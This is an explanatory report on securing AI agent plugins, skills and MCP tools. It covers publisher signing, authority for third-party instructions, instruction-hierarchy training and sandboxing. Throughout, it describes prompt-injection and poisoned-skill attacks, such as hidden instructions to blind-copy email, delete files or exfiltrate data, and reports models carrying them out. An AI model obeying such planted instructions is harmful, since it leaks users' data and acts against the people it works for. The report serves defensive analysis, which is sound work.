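A separate Python package, *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, implements ETDI, which is not part of MCP. Existing MCP servers work with the package unchanged, so ETDI is easier to adopt. But an operator who wants its protection has to decide how to handle unsigned tools, and nearly all tools are unsigned for now.

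*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols, goes further. It would wrap every MCP message in a signed envelope and give each agent a cryptographic "passport". Each message would also include a random number and a timestamp to prevent an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again. In the first version of the draft, Sharif specifies that a tool's signature covers its entire definition, which is sensible because attacks can also hide outside the main description, as some of Rashidi's did.

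Sharif's draft is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, so its presence there is not an endorsement. The current version dates from 21 August 2026 and expires on 22 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. The IETF's SCITT working group is developing a general system for logging signed statements about software, which could in principle include statements about skills.

Among package formats, the Universal Agentic Artifact Package Specification (UAAPS, 2026) covers signing in the most detail. The February draft of version 0.6.0 requires products at its top level to support checksums and either Sigstore or the older GPG signatures, verify signatures at installation, and handle SLSA-style build records. These products must also let companies require signatures and restrict installation to approved publishers.

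UAAPS requires clients to verify signatures only at its top level, "Publisher". A client can qualify for the level below, "Installer", without verifying any. This is a weakness because, if most agents stopped at "Installer", they could install signed packages without checking the signatures.

*InterSAGE* (2026) addresses the different question of how an agent can prove to other agents that it has the abilities it advertises. Before an agent may use a tool, the tool's provider checks the agent's credentials and whether its permissions cover what the tool needs, then issues it a signed credential that it can show to other agents. This would help the analyst's company if it offered its agent's services to others. It would also identify who runs the weekly-report server, but would not show whether that person is honest.

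### Why Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves signing out

Agent Plugins 1.0, the common format of the analyst's plugin, defines no layer for signatures, provenance or permissions and leaves them to each client. Kirschner explains that version 1.0 includes only skills and MCP servers because clients already handle them in much the same way. The maintainers will add a feature when several clients need it and are willing to define it the same way. Kirschner also argues that no single specification should try to solve every problem, and that finding a package is separate from trusting it.

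Crosley replies in *Agent Plugins 1.0* that a portable package without provenance is also "a portable attack format". Before August, an attacker had to repackage a malicious plugin for each product. Now one folder works in every client that supports the format, while each client or user has to detect the malicious plugin separately. Crosley thinks agent plugins need the safeguards that software packages have acquired, including lockfiles, review before installation and a way to return to an earlier version, but the new format supplies only the manifest.

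The maintainers' argument is convincing for permissions and sandboxing, where code editors and chat applications differ greatly, but it is weaker for signatures. Signing a folder involves the same mathematics in every client, and an author who had to sign the same plugin six different ways would probably not bother. A vendor could put its own signature in the part of the package reserved for its client, but the format requires other clients to ignore that part. The coalition could have added a standard place for an optional signature with little work and still let each client decide whom to trust.

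Kirschner's rule for new features would allow support for provenance, since it is an obvious need that clients share. Until the maintainers add it, the analyst can't tell from the package alone who made a plugin.

### Three failures of identity

The simplest way to exploit a trusted publisher is to imitate one, as postmark-mcp did. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* says the attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills used typosquatting, which means registering a name that people will mistake for another. The security company AIR described a newer campaign, TrojanPony, on 26 November, according to *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The attackers hid malware in imitations of popular coding skills, stole developers' credentials and used them to infect further projects. The campaign affected 487 GitHub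 repositories.

An attacker can instead take over the genuine address. AIR calls this SkillJacking, and nobody else has confirmed its count of 925 affected skills. CraftedSignal (2026) describes one method, which exploits marketplaces that store only a link to a skill's GitHub repository. If the owner renames the account, an attacker may be able to register the old username, recreate the repository and supply every later download. A study that CraftedSignal summarises found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories open to this attack. The most popular had over 2,000 downloads. GitHub protects only heavily used repositories, by permanently retiring their names.

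In the third case, the real publisher released the malicious prompt. In July 2025 an attacker added the prompt to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Amazon's build system had an access token with more permissions than it needed, and the attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then built the code into version 1.84.0 and published it. The prompt told an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installs, but Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customer lost anything.

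The measures described so far would have had very different effects on these attacks:

| Measure | Look-alike skill | Repository taken over by a stranger | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry check of publishers' names | Only if the copy uses the original publisher's verified name | No, if the attacker has acquired that name | No |
| Signature from a key the user already trusts | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker also has the key | No |
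| Build attestation | Only if the user knows the genuine repository | Only if the check uses the repository's permanent number | No |
| A second person's approval of every source change | No | No | Yes, if the token could not bypass it |

Victims of look-alikes often don't know which publisher is genuine. The MCP registry's check would have kept a stranger from listing a server under Postmark's web domain, but npm gives an unused name like "postmark-mcp" to whoever claims it first. A signature wouldn't have helped a new user either, because the impostor could have signed the package with its own key. Registries could compare each new name with those of well-known items. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* describes a planned program that would look for names that differ by a few letters, by neighbouring keys on the keyboard or only in spelling. This would catch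 names that exploit typing mistakes but not a plausible new name such as "weekly-report-official".

Models, like people, can be misled by false claims of official approval. Anbiaee and colleagues found that even the cautious Claude Sonnet 5 chose an attacker's copy of a tool in 26% of trials when the description also made such a claim. DeepSeek V3 chose tools with such a claim and matching inputs in an average of 70% of trials across five unrelated names. The researchers therefore want clients to label every tool with a verified provider. The client should base this label on its own check and display it separately from the description, because an attacker can write "officially verified" there.

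Keyless signing does not protect against a repository takeover if the client checks only names. An attacker who has acquired the publisher's username can get a Sigstore certificate with that name on it. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub builds also contain permanent numbers for the repository and its owner, which a recreated repository would not share, so a client that checks the numbers would reject the attacker's version. Domain names have the same problem, because somebody else can buy one when its registration lapses.

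If the attacker steals the owner's account instead of reusing an abandoned name, even the numbers will match. A separate signing key that the owner keeps offline would still protect users.

In the Amazon Q case, an attestation of origin would have been accurate, because the code came from Amazon's repository, Amazon's system built it, and Amazon published it. The attestation would have helped investigators find the malicious commit afterwards, but a client checking it beforehand would have approved the release. The attack had to be stopped in the repository, by giving the token fewer permissions or by requiring a second person to approve each change. SLSA now has a separate set of levels for source code, and the highest requires approval by two people.

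### Lost keys, revocation and small authors

A developer who signs with a long-lived key can lose it by losing a laptop. The next release then needs a new key, which the analyst's client can't distinguish from an attacker's. If the client accepts new keys without question, the signatures give no protection. If it rejects them, the analyst gets no more updates until someone confirms the change another way, such as by calling the developer. The Update Framework avoids this problem by giving a project several top-level keys and requiring a set number of them, perhaps three of five, to sign any replacement, so the project can still replace a key after losing it.

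Key theft is worse, because clients accept the thief's signatures until they are updated to reject the key. Revoking a key means publishing a notice that it is no longer valid, which works only if clients check for such notices regularly. Clients also need a reliable record of when each release was signed. If a thief copies the weekly-report developer's key on 1 September and the developer notices on the 20th, releases signed in August are still genuine, but the thief can sign a malicious one and backdate it to August. A transparency log prevents this by recording when each signature arrived.

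With Sigstore, developers have no long-lived key to lose or revoke, so the risk moves to the account that requests the certificates. An attacker who controls a developer's GitHub account can sign new releases for as long as the access lasts. Clients then have to block the bad releases individually or reject everything from that account after a certain date. Developers can set up alerts for new log entries in their name. Without an alert, the log helps only after someone becomes suspicious.

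Signing is also a lot of work for people who share a few pages of instructions for free. When it is difficult, authors may produce signatures that others can't verify, as happened on PyPI. For years Python authors could upload GPG signatures with their packages. In 2023, PyPI examined the keys behind three years of signatures, found that only 36% of those keys could be meaningfully verified, and dropped the feature. Sigstore is far easier, particularly for authors who already publish through GitHub. However, it makes authors depend on a large platform for their identity, and those who sign with an email address leave it in a public log permanently.

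A rule that agents may load only signed skills would therefore exclude many honest authors, while a determined attacker could meet it in minutes. Companies can instead review and sign skills themselves. The IT department could review the weekly-report plugin, store the reviewed version in its own catalogue, sign it with the company's key and let employees' agents accept only that key. The developer would not have to sign anything. The signature would mean that the IT department had approved these files, which is more useful to the analyst than a stranger's name.

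## Deciding how much authority third-party instructions get

Even after the IT department signs the weekly-report plugin, somebody still has to decide how far the agent should follow the plugin's instructions. On Monday the agent follows a stranger's text using the analyst's permissions, while her company operates the agent and owns the data. Suppose SKILL.md contains an instruction to copy the report to the regional managers. Its author may think this is helpful, the analyst may not have noticed it, and the company may have a rule against it. The agent needs a way to determine whose decision counts.

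### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper of 1988, explained the underlying problem with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory. Staff therefore gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory.
2. Users could ask the compiler for debugging information and name the file that should receive it.
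3. The company's billing records were in the same system directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging information.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler's code was correct until staff added the permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Similarly, an agent that has safely summarised customers' comments for months can become dangerous when somebody connects it to an email account.

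Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. A user who wants debugging information hands the compiler a capability for one file instead of a file name. Users have no capability for the billing file, so they can't hand one over. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a modern equivalent, in which the calling program opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capability systems are fundamentally different from systems that use lists of permissions.

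The analyst's agent is also a deputy. It acts with her authority, but the skill's author, the server's owner or a customer who types into the sales records can each supply the address it sends the report to. The mail system checks only whether the analyst may write to that address, and since she may write to anyone, the report is sent.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for agents too. Capabilities need more care with agents than they did at Tymshare, because a compiler's fixed code determines which capability it uses for each output, whereas an agent chooses its tools after reading everyone's text. Suppose the company splits the analyst's email access into one capability for the sales team's mailing list and another for all other addresses. The agent should get only the first, because an attacker who can steer an agent that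 holds both can also steer which one it uses.

### Full authority for whatever the analyst installs

Someone still has to decide how much authority to hand over. The simplest rule is that an instruction in an installed plugin counts as if the analyst had typed it herself:

1. The analyst may decide what her agent does with her permissions.
2. By installing the plugin, she decided that the agent should follow its instructions.
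3. The agent should therefore follow them as it would follow hers.

In its March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project observed that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. This rule is predictable, and nobody has to guess what an author meant.

The argument's weakest premise is that the analyst decided to follow the instructions. She installed her plugin before the server had sent its tool descriptions, and a person can hardly decide to follow text she has never seen. The people who installed the email skill that Liu and colleagues found wanted help with their mail, and none of them chose to blind-copy an attacker. Holding adults responsible for what they install may be a fair way to decide who pays for the damage, but the agent has to determine what its user wants done, and these users plainly didn't want a stranger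 reading their mail.

The first premise is doubtful in a workplace. The analyst can read personnel records because her job sometimes requires it, but her employer has not said she may let a plugin's author use that access.

The rule also fails once she installs two items. If an instruction in a currency converter's description redirects all email to a new address, it has her full authority, just like the weekly-report skill's instruction to write to the sales team. The agent has no reason to prefer the item that is actually about email, so tool shadowing would count as a legitimate instruction.

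### No authority, only information

The opposite rule treats installed text like a web page:

1. Only the people an agent works for can give it instructions.
2. The plugin's author is not one of them.
3. The agent should therefore treat the plugin's text as information and obey none of it.

This is clearly the right way to treat a customer's comment in the sales records, but nobody would install a skill whose instructions the agent never follows. The analyst types "write this week's sales report", and SKILL.md supplies the rest: query the last seven days, leave out cancelled orders, compare the total with the same week last year, and draw one chart. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models in general are useful because they follow instructions in text, and that attackers can exploit them for the same reason.

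An agent can use third-party instructions without giving their author authority over it, just as a cook can use a recipe without taking orders from the person who wrote it. If an analyst asks for a report and a third-party skill lists sensible steps for writing one, the agent follows those steps because they help it do what the analyst asked. This approach works well for most tool descriptions. For example, if a query tool accepts dates only in year-month-day order, the agent can use that format because the tool requires it, without treating the description as an order.

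But the analyst's request does not settle whether to leave out cancelled orders. The agent leaves them out because the skill's author decided it should, and the analyst installed the skill partly so that someone else would make such decisions. Prohibitions are even harder to treat as information. If a company writes a skill that forbids customers' names in reports, the agent has to obey it even when the user wants the names included. So the text of a skill must have some authority, though how far that authority extends remains open.

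### Authority for a stated purpose

A manager can let a consultant direct one project without letting the consultant run the department. The same idea gives a rule for agents:

1. The analyst can let somebody else direct part of her agent's work.
2. She installed the plugin for one purpose, the weekly sales report.
3. The author's instructions therefore count as long as they serve that purpose, and only within the access she has agreed to.

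Under this rule, the skill's author can decide that the report leaves out cancelled orders but cannot have the agent read the analyst's SSH keys. The currency converter's description can explain how to convert currencies but has no authority over email. Of the three rules, only this one explains both why a skill works and why its author doesn't get all of the analyst's authority.

A skill's author can state its purpose as broadly as they like. A skill for "sales reports and data backup" would seem to authorise copying the whole database. The purpose therefore has to come from the installer or the operator. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, 2026) gives an invented example of an assistant that summarises a support ticket. Before the model reads anything, the application records who is asking, the purpose, the ticket the assistant may read and the one place where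 the summary may appear. None of this information comes from the ticket or from a plan the model has written. If the ticket contains an instruction to send an email, the attempt fails because email is not in the record.

Judging whether an instruction serves the purpose is also hard, and the model under attack usually has to do it. Attackers supply plausible reasons for their instructions, such as the false routing problem in Invariant Labs' email attack. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systematization of Knowledge* that a model may read a malicious document and mistakenly conclude that it has permission to delete a database. The best response is to let the model decide only questions of method, such as which orders to count. Limits that the model cannot change should determine which data it may read and who may receive the results.

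Whatever a skill's purpose, its instructions can cause some harm without going beyond it. A malicious author could have the agent inflate the sales figures, and every step would still be part of writing the report. Limits on authority don't prevent this, so the company has to rely on reviewing the skill and having somebody check the figures.

### Published rules on whose instructions count

Model developers publish rules for how their models should rank instructions, though the models don't always follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the most explicit ranking. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then system messages, developers, users, and guidelines that context can override. ("Developer" here means whoever builds an application on the model, not whoever wrote a plugin.) Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless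 someone with authority has delegated it to that text.

OpenAI treats outside text as information by default, but allows authority to be delegated to it as an exception. In one of its examples, a user asks the model to follow the security procedures on the company's wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to add instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights. The user did delegate authority to the page, but that authority doesn't cover steps that contradict what an IT department would normally want, so the model should point them out and ask before changing anything.

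Tool descriptions don't fit neatly into the ranking. Under the Spec, the list of tools and their documentation is part of a system or developer message, and unquoted text in such a message has that message's authority. A literal reading lets a third party's description outrank the user if the application pastes it in as plain text, but gives it no authority if the application quotes it. OpenAI probably intended neither result, because the first gives the weekly-report server's owner power over the analyst and the second ignores the trust she placed in the plugin.

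Skills have no level of their own in the ranking. A client usually loads a skill's name and description into the system prompt, but if the agent opens SKILL.md with a file-reading tool, the text arrives as a tool result. The skill's name and description would then have high authority, while its instructions would have none. In practice OpenAI expects skills to steer the model, and its *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revise their skill descriptions and AGENTS.md files along with their task prompts. The most sensible reading is that installing a skill delegates authority to it, but the ranking does not specify how much.

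OpenAI released a new edition of the Spec on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found the ranking essentially unchanged. Manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk, and the model should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. OpenAI acknowledges in the new edition that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

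Nobody used to be able to override the rule that a model should limit the side effects of its actions. The rule is now at user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. If an installed skill had the user's full authority, its author could set the rule aside too, which makes the unanswered question of how much authority skills should get more important. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference.

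Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) bases an instruction's authority on who gives it rather than on the message that contains it. It recognises three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should consider them when deciding how to help but should not simply follow them. A skill's author is not a principal, so a skill can get its authority only from the operator or user who installed it. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said it might give Claude further guidance on matters such as tool integrations.

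OpenAI and Anthropic would probably reach the same answer on the altered wiki page, but for different reasons. Under OpenAI's ranking, the model considers which message contains an instruction and whether anyone delegated authority to it. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement of what its principals want. Anthropic's approach could suit skills better because it doesn't depend on how the text reached the context, but operators will find it harder to predict.

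MCP does not rank instructions at all. Its specification deals instead with a server's annotations, four of which are yes-or-no hints about what a tool does:

| Hint | What it tells the client | Assumed if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call does no further harm | No |
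| Open-world | It deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

A server can label a tool "read-only" and still delete the user's files. While the protocol's designers were discussing these hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers' post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one, and leaves enforcement to authorisation systems and other controls outside the annotations.

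These rules concern what a tool does, and leave open whether the text of its description may direct the agent. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Text in a tool description | Tool results | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Depends on how the application presents it | No authority unless somebody delegates it | No level of their own |
| Anthropic's constitution | Its author is not a principal | Information | Their author is not a principal |
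| MCP specification and March 2026 post | No rank, but clients must distrust annotations from untrusted servers | Possibly untrusted if the tool deals with the outside world | Not covered in the post |

### What the analyst agrees to when she installs a plugin

If the authority of third-party instructions depends on delegation, it depends largely on what the installer agreed to. At present, installers agree to very little that anyone could identify later. The MCP maintainers knew of no client whose approval prompts used annotations to explain a tool. Gaire and colleagues report that a person's approval is the main, and often the only, defence against harmful tool calls.

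Her consent would limit the plugin only if the installation screen recorded what the plugin is for, which data it may read, who may receive the results and when the permission ends. The Model Spec describes a similar record for agents in general, with fields for permitted tools, a deadline, a maximum cost and other restrictions. Every such record must have an expiry time, after which the agent stops until somebody renews the record.

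Consent also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. The analyst can let the plugin send email in her name, but she can't agree on behalf of her employer that a stranger's server may see the sales figures, or on behalf of her colleagues that it may see their personnel files. The company should make those decisions before she sees the plugin, rather than leave them to a prompt on her screen.

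Asking for approval more often leads people to approve everything out of habit, as OpenAI also warns. Optional safety settings don't work well either. For example, only about 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turn on its read-only mode. It would be better to give a newly installed item narrow access by default, get one precise approval, and ask again only when a task needs access beyond what the user approved.

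### Least privilege as an intersection

Least privilege is the old security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. For an installed item, three lists matter:

- *H* is what the installer holds, meaning everything her own account may do.
- *G* is what she or the operator granted to the item.
- *T* is what the present task needs.

The item may use only what appears in all three, which in the notation of sets is *H* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*.

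Suppose an analyst can read sales and personnel data and email anyone. She has allowed a plugin to read sales data and email her colleagues, and Monday's task requires it to read sales data and email one mailing list. The plugin also asked for permission to correct errors in the sales records, and she agreed, although her own account can only read them. This Monday, the records contain an error that needs correcting.

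| Action | Does she hold it? | Did she grant it? | Does the task need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email the sales team's list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email another colleague | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Email an outside address | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read personnel data | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Correct a sales record | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

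The last row prevents a confused deputy problem. The plugin's server may have its own account that can change the database, and without the first list the analyst could use that account to make changes her employer never allowed her to make.

The list of grants matters most when a task expands. If the analyst's manager asks for sales per employee, the task requires headcounts, which she is allowed to look up but the plugin is not, because she never granted it access to personnel data. She can extend the grant, or she can look up the headcounts herself and give the agent the totals, which keeps the individual records off a third party's server.

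The permission lists have to cover combinations of data and recipient. Suppose the analyst prepares a salary review using a different item that may read personnel data, then runs the weekly-report skill in the same agent session. The personnel records are still in the context, and the skill may write to the sales list, so the agent could email salaries to the sales team even though each item stayed within its permissions. The skill's entry should therefore be "send sales data to the sales list", and the company should keep the two tasks in separate sessions. The MCP maintainers discuss a related rule, under which a client blocks tools that reach the outside world once a session has accessed private data.

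A remote tool is a recipient as well, so the lists also have to state which data may reach the developer's server.

The application should take the list for each task from a workflow that a person has chosen, as in alokrm's example, and not from the skill. This is easy for a report that is the same every Monday but much harder for a request like "find out why sales fell in the north", because nobody knows beforehand which data will matter. OpenAI's approach to such tasks is for the model to propose a scope and wait for approval. In its example of booking a business trip, the model lists the flights, the hotel, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit before it books anything. An agent could propose data and recipients in the same way, but the analyst would have to read the proposal carefully, because text from an installed item may have influenced it.

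### A company skill that conflicts with an employee's request

Suppose the IT department installs a skill on every agent in the company that restricts sales reports to the sales list, and the analyst asks her agent to send one to an outside consultant. Because the company operates the agent, it is the operator in Anthropic's terms and the developer in OpenAI's ranking, which places developers above users. The agent should follow the skill and tell her so, and she can raise it with her manager.

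Other conflicts are less clear. If the same skill specifies English and she wants a French version for the Paris office, the company probably meant English as a default. The Model Spec directs models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, but an agent may misjudge that intention. Whoever writes a company skill can avoid this by marking which sentences are rules and which are preferences.

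The company may also have taken the skill from an outside author. Installing it for everyone makes its reporting rules company policy, but it would be odd to treat a sentence recommending the author's paid service as policy too. Like the analyst, the company delegates authority to the skill only for the skill's purpose, and the reviewer should have removed the sentence.

Company skills are hard to recognise in practice, because a skill the analyst downloaded herself can also contain the words "company policy". The model should get the information about who installed each skill from the client's own records.

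### A skill that loads another

The weekly-report skill may include an instruction to use a charting skill by another author. If the analyst hasn't installed the charting skill, that instruction doesn't authorize the agent to fetch it, because her decision to trust the first author doesn't cover the second.

If the analyst has installed the charting skill, it may have broader permissions than the weekly-report skill. For example, she might have allowed it to publish pictures on a public website for her blog. The weekly-report skill, which has no permission to publish anything, could then get the sales figures published by requesting a chart, making the charting skill a confused deputy. When one item calls another, the call should therefore have only the permissions granted to both. If the analyst asks for a blog chart directly, the charting skill can use all of its own permissions.

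OpenAI applies the same principle to agents that hand work to other agents, which must all keep to the original scope and respect later changes to it, including an order to stop. The principle is harder to apply when one skill loads after another, because both skills' instructions end up in the same context and nobody can be certain afterwards which of them led to a particular call. The client can avoid having to work this out by applying the narrower permissions from when the second skill loads until the task ends.

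### A workflow that uses its author's credentials

In the examples so far, the agent has used the installer's permissions, but on workflow platforms it can use the author's. Suppose a colleague in finance builds a workflow that reads sales and personnel data through her own stored account, then shares it with the analyst's team. An intern who runs it uses the colleague's access, and if the workflow contains an agent that takes free-text questions, the intern can ask it for anyone's salary.

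The workflow is in almost the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the intern decides what to ask for and the author's credentials determine whether the workflow can get it. It would be safer to follow alokrm's advice and check access as the actual user, rather than with the broad rights of a shared agent identity. The workflow could then read only what both the author and the intern are allowed to read.

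Applied without exception, this rule would forbid some useful workflows. The finance colleague may want to show the team each department's total payroll because the team can't read the individual records. Tymshare similarly wanted the compiler to update a statistics file that users could not write to. A workflow can safely run with its author's access if it performs one fixed query, returns only totals, and accepts no input that could change either. An agent that writes its own queries is a poor choice for such a workflow. The author also needs permission from whoever is responsible for the data.

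If an imported template contains no credentials and asks the importer to connect an account, the importer's permissions apply, and she should treat the template like any other installed item.

### An update after approval

The analyst approved version 1.0 of the skill, and the author now publishes version 1.1. Under the rule of full authority, one might argue that she chose to trust the author, so her approval also covers the new text. If she delegated authority only to particular instructions for a particular purpose, the new text has no authority until somebody approves it. The Model Spec supports the second view. It says a model should ask before taking any consequential action in certain cases, including when an attacker has corrupted a web page since the user last checked it.

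She could agree in advance to whatever the developer publishes, but she would be trusting every future version from someone she has never heard of.

A company should automatically accept updates that request no new permissions only where the existing permissions are so narrow that it could tolerate their misuse. Automatic approval would save a lot of work, and the intersection rule would still keep an altered skill away from personnel data, but an update can misuse the permissions it already has. The malicious version of postmark-mcp needed no new access to blind-copy every email, because it already had permission to send email. A plugin that shows the sales team's figures to a third party's server does not meet the condition for automatic approval, so someone should read version 1.1 before the agent uses it.

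## Enforcing those limits

The company has decided that the weekly-report plugin may read sales data and email one mailing list, but the agent can still do more than that unless something stops it. The model can decline instructions that exceed those limits, or a program outside the model can block the resulting actions. Training has made models much better at declining, but an attacker who finds the right wording can still get them to comply. A program that checks only an email's recipient is unaffected by the wording of the instructions.

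### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results, in that order. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines this ranking precisely. The model starts with every possible response and keeps only those that satisfy the highest-ranking instruction. It then narrows the set with each lower instruction in turn, skipping any that would leave no responses. If a system message forbids revealing a PIN, a user can still get an answer in French, but not the PIN.

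The training works like this:

1. A high-ranking message sets a simple rule, and a short program can check whether a reply breaks it.
2. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the first model break the rule. It tries each draft on the first model and revises it.
3. The first model answers the final draft several times, and the program scores the answers.
4. Training reinforces the answers that kept to the rule.

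This raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test from 44% to 100%.

A model can also score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious, so the researchers included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that isn't secret. When they left these out, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even the full training slightly weakened the model's chat answers, which won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

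Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers broke the original model's rules in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model's in 11.7%. Adding a second copy of the model as a monitor to check each answer reduced that rate to 7.1%.

Other researchers have varied the method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about which instruction ranks higher before answering. This cut attack success by up to 20 percentage points. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations at the top level as the most serious.

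Reasoning doesn't always help. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model may miss an instruction, misjudge which one ranks higher, or reason correctly but still give an answer that breaks the rule. In a similar failure, Claude Sonnet 5 identified a poisoned tool description as an injection but sent the data anyway.

### Text in tool descriptions and skills

Training on the ranking mostly protects against instructions in low-ranking messages, but tool descriptions often appear in high-ranking ones. Obeying system messages more faithfully wouldn't obviously help a model resist a poisoned description in one, unless the client marks the description as third-party text. In the July 2026 tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, descriptions in Chinese or German that presented data theft as a required compliance step succeeded 66% of the time.

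*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) added harmful instructions to 23 ordinary skills. Some were harmful in any setting, while others were harmful only in some contexts, such as an instruction to back up every presentation to an outside server. Without further guidance, agents carried out from 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent instructions.

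The researchers also added a warning to the system prompt that such actions broke company policy, which reduced the average rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. But when the attacker also controlled one sentence in the skill's description, which loads into the same system prompt, the rate rose back to 43.7% despite the warning. Policies that explicitly authorised an action made some models less likely to carry it out.

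All these models now have successors, but the problem has persisted through at least one new generation. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), attacks through skills and similar material made GPT-5.5 running in Codex behave unsafely in 41.8% of cases.

### Why a low success rate is not a boundary

Attackers can try more than once, which raises their chance of success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

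If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real figures are lower, probably because some targets resist every attempt and others fail quickly. The lower figures don't help the analyst much, since an attacker can test wordings on a private copy of the same agent and publish only the one that worked.

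A security boundary has to hold whatever the attacker writes. If the company's mail system rejects mail to every address except the sales list, no wording in a skill can change that. The mail system may still have a bug, or the company may have set the wrong rule, but the IT department can find and fix either.

The same reasoning applies to rules a company writes for its own agents. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises using a skill for procedures that need judgement and a hook, which the client runs as code, for requirements that must hold every time.

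### Permissions and credentials for each item

The simplest outside limit is a list of the tools and data each item may use and the recipients it may send data to. The client checks every call against the list and blocks anything else. But according to *SkillGuard* (2026), most clients have little control over a skill once the model has chosen it.

Operators cannot rely on the existing tools field in SKILL.md to enforce these limits. Li, Wu and colleagues found that Claude Code takes the field into account when authorising tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. The sandbox proposed in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* would confine a skill to the capabilities it declares, even if it tried to gain more while running. But a malicious author can declare whatever the attack needs, so the operator should set the list of allowed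 capabilities. *SkillScope* (2026) goes further and allows an action only if the current task permits it and needs it.

Broad permissions leave a lot of room for data theft. SkillGuard, for example, gives each skill a set of capabilities and blocks calls outside it. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tested it on Claude Code with malicious skills from published collections. Stolen data or other unauthorised messages got out in 33.3% of runs without a defence and in 22.2% with SkillGuard, which stopped none of the attacks the agent attempted. It checked whether a skill could run a shell command, but not where the command sent data.

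Short-lived credentials let the systems that hold the data do part of the checking. For example, the sales database could issue the agent a token that lets it read only the sales tables and expires after an hour. The database would refuse a request for personnel records, whatever had led the agent to make it, and a thief who found the token after it expired couldn't use it. The token can still be misused within the hour, and the IT department has to set up a separate one for each item.

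### Sandboxed files and network

A sandbox limits what programs can access, including scripts that the model runs without reading. The analyst's agent could run in a container that holds the plugin and one folder for finished reports, but not her home folder, SSH keys or saved passwords. All its network traffic could pass through a proxy that allows connections only to approved addresses.

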